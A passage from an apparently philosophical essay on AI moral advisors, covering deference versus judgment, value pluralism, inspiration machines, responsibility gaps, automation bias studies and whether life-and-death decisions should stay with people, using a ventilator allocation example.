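Defenders of machine advice can reply that an argument is no worse for coming from a source that doesn't care about it. Landes and colleagues give the example of Sonja and Rahij, two researchers with a running joke that the other has messed up the statistics in their latest paper. When Rahij makes the joke, Sonja thinks back over her draft and realizes that she did make a mistake. Rahij knew nothing about the error, but Sonja learned about it because she could check her own work. Rodríguez-López and Rueda similarly argue that a system can help people see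 the reasons for different choices, whether or not it understands those reasons.

There is also some evidence of competence. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* points out that models decide which safety-related questions from millions of users to answer and which to deflect. The moral philosopher who wrote it takes this as a sign of remarkable ability at one kind of reasoning about what ought to be done.

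The reply about reasons gives good grounds for listening to a machine, but not for deferring to one. If the doctor can assess the advisor's reasons, she no longer has to take its word. If she can't, she is relying on its record, which brings back the problem of how to measure that record. The problem would be worse with a system far more capable than any person. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) considers the possibility that most people could not understand such a system's moral judgments. Users could then neither follow the system's reasons nor tell a profound insight from a serious mistake.

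### Values that don't form a system

Given that Paris is west of Prague, a computer can work out that Prague is east of Paris. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) calls such truths systematic because they don't contradict one another and many of them follow from others. In principle, language models can use these connections to fill gaps in their training data and correct mistakes. A detective can similarly expose witnesses who have agreed on a false story, because the story eventually conflicts with something she knows to be true.

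Queloz argues that moral truths may not be systematic. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, that some of them conflict by their nature, and that no common unit or fixed order of priority settles the conflicts. Truthfulness can conflict with kindness, for example, and justice with mercy. Two conflicting values may both be genuine, whereas at least one of two conflicting beliefs about geography must be false, so a model can't infer from a conflict between values that it has made an error. If pluralists are right, a model has less basis for extending its judgments from familiar moral cases to new ones.

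The ventilator case fits this description. The older man arrived earlier, the younger woman has better odds, and neither consideration cancels the other. Queloz notes that the overruled value remains as regret and may call for an apology or an attempt to make amends. The doctor may owe the man's family an explanation even if she chose correctly, and the recommendation "Treat the younger patient" leaves this out.

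Pluralism also raises a question about the 95% score, which assumes that every case has one right answer. Queloz discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. A one-point rise in the woman's odds would settle the matter if the two patients had exactly equal claims, but it might not if their claims are on a par. In that case, a doctor who picked either patient would have made no mistake for an advisor to correct.

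However, pluralists don't have to say that every choice is on a par. Queloz accepts that people can have good reasons to rank one value above another in a particular situation, even without a common unit. Nearly everyone would think it a mistake to give the ventilator to someone with a 2% chance because he arrived a minute before someone with a 90% chance. An advisor could avoid such mistakes better than a tired doctor, and deferring to it would then prevent real errors, though fewer than the figures suggest.

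Queloz has a further argument, which he thinks holds even if the advisor has a good record. The question "What should I do?" can mean "What do the relevant considerations recommend?", which an advisor could answer. It can also be the doctor's question of whether to act on that answer, which only she can settle. Even if she resolves always to follow the advisor, she will still have to decide when and how to act.

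This is true, but it is no reason for her to reject the advisor's verdict, because she can make the decision her own by choosing to follow it. Queloz's best example of a personal decision is the choice between a career in philosophy and one in consulting, where it makes sense to ask what matters most to the person choosing. That question makes less sense for the ventilator decision, because a patient's life shouldn't depend on whether the doctor on duty cares most about queues or survival odds.

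Personalized advisors, which work from the user's own values, also have this problem, because they would reproduce the differences between the two doctors. The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger has argued that the personal nature of such decisions is a reason to prefer general advisors to personalized ones. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Queloz develops her argument but concludes that both kinds are limited because moral truth is not systematic. A general advisor would treat the two doctors alike, but its designers would have to choose how to weigh arrival against survival, and under pluralism there is no formula for that.

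An advisor can still help by listing the values at stake. Queloz describes Kaleido, a model that generates 100 considerations for a situation, removes irrelevant and repeated ones, and explains whether each of the rest supports or opposes the action. The list might remind the doctor of something she had forgotten. But Kaleido's relevance scores mainly reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value in such a situation, rather than how much it should count. General models may also overlook some values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that they relied on a narrower range of values than people did, although prompting them to consider more substantially reduced the difference.

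### Whether reliance weakens judgment

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that people who rely on machines for moral decisions will lose the ability to make those decisions themselves. As Landes and colleagues explain her view, moral skill requires practice under the right conditions, including close attention to what matters in each situation. A doctor who always defers to a machine gets less of this practice. Vallor thinks we would be "diminished as creatures" if we couldn't act justly or compassionately without a machine, even if we still did the right thing with one.

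Landes and colleagues cite mixed evidence from outside ethics. A 2020 study found that habitual GPS use worsened people's spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. A 2021 study found that professional players of the board game Go improved after seeing how AI programs played. The difference may be that a driver can follow directions without learning the route, while a Go player who studies a program's moves still has to choose her own. If so, this suggests that how people use a moral advisor matters more than how often they use it. But doctors don't get feedback on their moral decisions the way Go players do when they win or lose.

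Rodríguez-López and Rueda dismissed the related fear that advice turns people into "moral cripples", because it was an empirical claim without supporting data. They were right that critics needed evidence, but a lack of data doesn't show that advice is harmless.

Even if years of deferring made the doctor's own judgment no better than a coin toss, she would still get more choices right than she used to, unless the advisor was unavailable for more than a third of them. Vallor could reply that moral skill is valuable in itself. That is plausible, but the patient who should have the ventilator has a strong claim to the more accurate decision.

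The better reason to preserve the doctor's skill is that the hospital needs it to check the advisor. If the doctor is right 80% of the time, the advisor is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree in 23% of cases. If a software update cuts the advisor's accuracy to 70%, they disagree in 38% of cases, and someone should notice the increase. But the update doesn't change how often they disagree if the doctor's judgment is no better than a coin toss, which keeps the rate at half of all cases, or if she has stopped forming her own view, which keeps it at zero.

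Landes and colleagues describe a similar argument by the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who thinks we owe it to one another to use our moral judgment. In her view, people who only defer are free-riding on everyone else's efforts to work out what is right and to catch the mistakes of those in authority. A hospital could respond by having doctors judge a sample of cases before they see any advice. The doctors would get practice, and the hospital could track how often they disagree with the advisor, though this wouldn't show which of them is right.

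### Advice that inspires

Landes and colleagues want designers to avoid the problem by building what they call inspiration machines. An inspiration machine directs users' attention to something and leaves them to reach the conclusion themselves, whereas an authority machine tells them what to do and is meant to be followed. Similarly, if Rahij wants Sonja to know that it's raining, he can point at the window and let her see for herself instead of telling her.

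Landes and colleagues favour Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant, but they don't think an inspiration machine has to stick to questions. It could tell the doctor that her answers fit the doctrine of double effect, or even assert that the younger patient should have the ventilator, as long as she takes what it says seriously enough to think about it but doesn't simply obey.

Lang (2025) argues in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that a personalized advisor should reason together with its user and confront her with discrepancies between the values she states, the values she aspires to and what she does. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype that gives users an opposing opinion to help them clarify their own values.

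Leaving the conclusion to the user can lead to avoidable deaths if she is a worse judge than the advisor. In the 230 cases where the doctor and the advisor would disagree, the doctor would be wrong in 190 and right in 40. Suppose an inspiration machine leads her to change her mind in 130 of the 190 and in 10 of the 40. Including the 10 cases that both get wrong, she would make 80 mistakes in 1,000 choices, compared with 200 if she decided alone and 50 if she always deferred to the advisor. To do better than deferring, she would have to reject more of the advisor's wrong verdicts than correct ones. In this example, she rejects 30 wrong verdicts and 60 correct ones.

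An authority machine would therefore be the better choice in an emergency if its record were genuine. In the ventilator case, nobody can establish that record, and a doctor who defers could be adopting a panel's prejudice or a designer's preference for ranking patients by chance of survival rather than order of arrival. Her decision is easier to justify if she uses the software for survival estimates, which the hospital can check, and looks for a reason she can defend before changing her mind about how to choose between the patients.

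The inspiration machine is more useful to the committee that writes the hospital's policy. The committee has weeks to consider whether a patient's place in the queue should ever outweigh another patient's better odds, and by how much. It can use the software to find the strongest arguments against each draft, and ask patients, disabled people and intensive-care staff about the software's suggestions. In an emergency, the doctor would then follow a rule that the committee can explain to the older man's family.

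## Who is responsible when a machine's advice leads to a death

Suppose the doctor follows her advisor and gives the ventilator to the younger woman, and the older man dies. His family may want to know who is to blame, who should compensate them and who owes them an explanation, and each question can have a different answer.

Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame for a death only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. A nurse who gives a fatal drug because someone switched the labels has caused a death but may not deserve blame. Legal liability doesn't always depend on blame, since the law can make a company pay for a defective product even if nobody there was careless. Answerability is a duty to explain what one did. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era?* (2022) points out that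 answerable people aren't necessarily at fault, because blame depends on how good their answer is. The doctor owes the man's family an explanation even if she chose correctly.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which, because a machine was involved, no person seems fairly to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will produce more and more of these harms. His argument has five steps:

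1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and they can't control what they can't predict.
2. Control normally passes from maker to user through the operating manual. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is, because candles aren't supposed to do that.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules. For example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building might leave an executive waiting for half an hour. The maker couldn't have predicted this, and the user didn't choose it.
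4. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. There will therefore be harms for which it is unjust to blame either the maker or the user.

The first step is too demanding if it means predicting each particular error. A maker who can't tell which patients a program will misdiagnose may still know that it misdiagnoses 3% of them. Matthias sets such statistics aside because they don't guarantee that a machine won't err. But we blame drunk drivers for taking an unreasonable risk, even though they can't predict whom they will hit. A maker can likewise deserve blame for selling a program that is wrong too often.

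This leaves harms that occur even though everyone took reasonable care. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for instance through insurance and taxes. Learning machines may make such accidents more common without creating a new moral problem.

### When a person makes the final choice

The argument doesn't seem to apply to moral advisor systems, because they leave the decision to a person. Matthias considered a similar arrangement for a program that detects lung cancer in biopsies, in which an expert would check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejected this because the program was meant for places without an expert, and added that nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. That isn't true of advice, since experts can also benefit from a second opinion.

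In their 2022 work on moral advisors, the philosopher Mihaela Constantinescu and her colleagues drew on Aristotle to set four conditions for moral responsibility. An agent must cause the outcome on its own initiative, act without coercion, know the relevant circumstances and be able to weigh the moral significance of what it does.

Constantinescu and her colleagues imagine a man called Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do nothing, Zack will die and his organs will save three people. If they intervene, he may live another ten years with a poor quality of life. Adam asks an artificial moral advisor and does what it recommends. Constantinescu and her colleagues argue that the advisor meets none of the four conditions for moral responsibility, so the responsibility is human. Adam chose to consult the advisor, and he gives or withholds consent.

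They also deny that responsibility is a fixed quantity, with a smaller share left for the user when a machine helps. A good advisor gives its user more knowledge and helps her deliberate, so she deserves more blame than an unaided person if she decides badly and more praise if she decides well.

Constantinescu and her colleagues make a good case that the advisor isn't to blame, but it doesn't follow that Adam bears all the responsibility. Their own conditions for responsibility can partly excuse him. In one of Aristotle's examples, someone gives a thirsty person a drink without knowing it is poisoned. A doctor who relies on a false survival estimate may be in the same position, because bad advice reduces her knowledge. They accept that responsibility comes in degrees, and they leave the question of how to divide it among people to other work.

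### How well people check advice

The argument that the user is responsible is less convincing if users can't resist bad advice. *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) tested whether they can in three experiments. Americans chose between a friend and a stranger when duty favoured the stranger. Some played a recruiter filling a job, some a prosecutor deciding whose firm to raid, and some a health official filling one place on a list for donated kidneys. An advisor told them whether it was acceptable to favour the friend. The researchers recruited 2,017 people and analysed the 1,593 who passed a comprehension check. The table shows how many leaned towards the friend.

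| Advisor | Told it was acceptable | Told it was unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 43% | 23% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 34% | 20% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% |

Participants ignored the criminal's advice, but the algorithm that imitated criminals influenced them about as much as the impartial person did. About three-quarters of all participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice, while more than half thought most other people would not have.

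The evidence for a difference between the criminal and the algorithm is weaker than it looks. Krügel and colleagues tested the two advisors at different times instead of randomly assigning people to them. Nearly two-thirds of the criminal's group were men, compared with about two-fifths of the algorithm's. The difference still remained after they adjusted for sex, age and some attitudes.

Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea" in a later presentation, *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (2023). This is too strong, because most participants favoured the stranger whatever the advice. Human judgment limited the damage from bad advice but didn't prevent it.

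Findings on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, also vary. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80% and 20% correctly.

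A system that is rarely wrong does much less damage. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. The AI's suggestion was wrong in 120 cases, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologists had also been wrong without the AI, so it misled them only 12 times. They corrected 477 of their own mistakes while using it.

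In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. After seeing an AI's estimate, they corrected 29 wrong judgments and abandoned 38 right ones. Time pressure didn't make them abandon right judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Explaining the AI's advice may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

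Training might help people judge how far to trust a machine's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them reconsider. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability better than did the trust of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers can't prove that training caused the difference. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited completed the survey, and those who did weren't choosing real targets.

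### Blaming the nearest person

When a human check fails, the person doing the checking is the easiest to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology instead of the person.

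One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. American news reports emphasized the pilots' mistakes, but Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that pilots' skills deteriorate when automation does most of the flying, so the automation had made the crew less able to save the plane.

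She also discusses the self-driving Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg. The car was a Volvo whose own automatic braking would probably have prevented the collision, but it didn't work while Uber's software was driving. Within days of the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while Uber faced no criminal charges. She may have been looking at her phone, but a person in a moral crumple zone can deserve some blame and still get far too much.

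Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, software errors in a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the machine. The technicians had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned. Investigators had also spent months studying the causes before the accidents became widely known, so the public didn't have to guess what had gone wrong.

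An officer who has to approve 100 attacks in a shift risks becoming a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Her superiors could cite her approval as proof that a human was responsible. But they set her workload, so they are largely responsible for a mistake she had no time to find.

### Four doctors and a car owner

If the doctor follows bad advice, her blame depends on whether she could have noticed the mistake. Suppose the advisor used the wrong file, and the younger woman's real chance of survival was only 10%. The doctor deserves some blame if the wrong name was on her screen. If the software did not show its sources, more of the blame belongs to those who designed, tested or bought it. She has less excuse for following advice based on a bad moral reason, such as that the older man's life counts for less because he is disabled.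 If the advisor displays that reason, she can see what is wrong with it without knowing any hidden facts.

A second doctor overrides good advice and treats the older man, who dies. Her decision is defensible if hospital policy allows treating patients in order of arrival, but not if she just distrusts computers. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. That stress partly excuses the crew, and the stress of a crowded emergency ward could partly excuse the doctor.

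Good advice can also turn out badly. If the younger woman had a 70% chance of survival, three in ten patients chosen on such odds will die, so her death is not evidence of a mistake. Nobody is to blame, and there is no responsibility gap to fill. The doctor still has to explain her decision to both families, who know only that both patients died.

A doctor who never consults an available advisor may be as negligent as one who doesn't order a blood test, if the advisor gives well-tested survival estimates. It is not negligent to ignore a machine's verdict on which patient ought to live, because nobody has shown that such verdicts are reliable. Constantinescu and her colleagues claim that users can deserve more blame than non-users. This does not necessarily reward doctors for not asking, since Aristotle didn't excuse people whose ignorance was their own fault, such as someone who was drunk.

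A car owner who chooses an egoistic ethics setting has months to think about it but no control over the manoeuvre that kills someone. Her responsibility depends partly on whether the setting changed the outcome. In the earlier example with three pedestrians, the car holds its course only if the setting values the passenger's life at more than about 3.4 times each pedestrian's. If she chose a higher ratio and the pedestrians died, her choice contributed to their deaths. If the car would have hit them at any setting, her choice did not contribute, though she still chose to put strangers at greater risk. The maker that offered the setting and the regulator that allowed it also bear responsibility, and they probably knew more about its effects than she did.

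### Records and reasons

A hospital can tell these cases apart afterwards only if it recorded what the advisor recommended, which facts the advisor used, and what the doctor thought before and after she saw the advice. The record of what she thought before is especially useful because people are bad at working out later how advice affected them.

If doctors have to give reasons only when they override an advisor, following it becomes the easier option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Requiring a reason for following advice as well would remove this difference in effort. A doctor with ten minutes can write a sentence, but an officer with less than five minutes per target would probably paste in the same one every time. The rule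 therefore also needs a limit on workload.

Another option is for the person to decide and the machine to check the decision. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023) favours this because, in an experiment, people who were supposed to correct a machine's bad decisions took advantage of those decisions instead. The participants were playing a game about taking another player's money, so they had a selfish motive that most doctors lack. Still, a doctor who decides first has to form her own view, and the advisor can then flag a fact she missed.

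### Liability for makers

Making companies liable puts the cost on those who can fix the system, and it can compensate the victim's family even when nobody deserves blame. It also makes it harder to blame the machine. Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent helps its creators avoid responsibility.

Companies can try to pass liability back to users through warnings, as in Matthias's account of the operating manual. When Tesla released its Autosteer software in 2015, Elon Musk said drivers had to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel. Such a warning is fair only if people can follow it, and people are bad at staying alert while a machine does nearly all the driving.

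Liability works better for factual errors than for bad moral advice. A court can compare an advisor's survival estimates with hospital records, but it would need a legal standard, such as a ban on discrimination, to find moral advice defective. Without one, it would have to answer the moral question itself. Companies afraid of lawsuits might also make their advice too vague to be useful.

### Reserving decisions for people

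According to a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.

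Oversight protects little, however, unless the person responsible for it has the time to investigate and the authority to refuse.

A serious objection to reserving decisions for people is that it can lead to deaths. Where there is no pathologist, patients may get no diagnosis at all if a human has to make it. Experts can also fail to use good advice. In the lung trial, the pathologists' final diagnosis was wrong 460 times and the AI's suggestion was wrong 120 times, so in at least 340 cases the pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing a correct suggestion. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone.

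This is a strong argument against reserving diagnosis for people wherever a machine is reliably better at it. It is much weaker for decisions about who gets the only ventilator, because no comparable record shows that machines make those decisions better. A hospital could accept the software's survival estimates without a doctor approving each one, and still require a doctor to decide how much weight to give them against the older man's earlier arrival.
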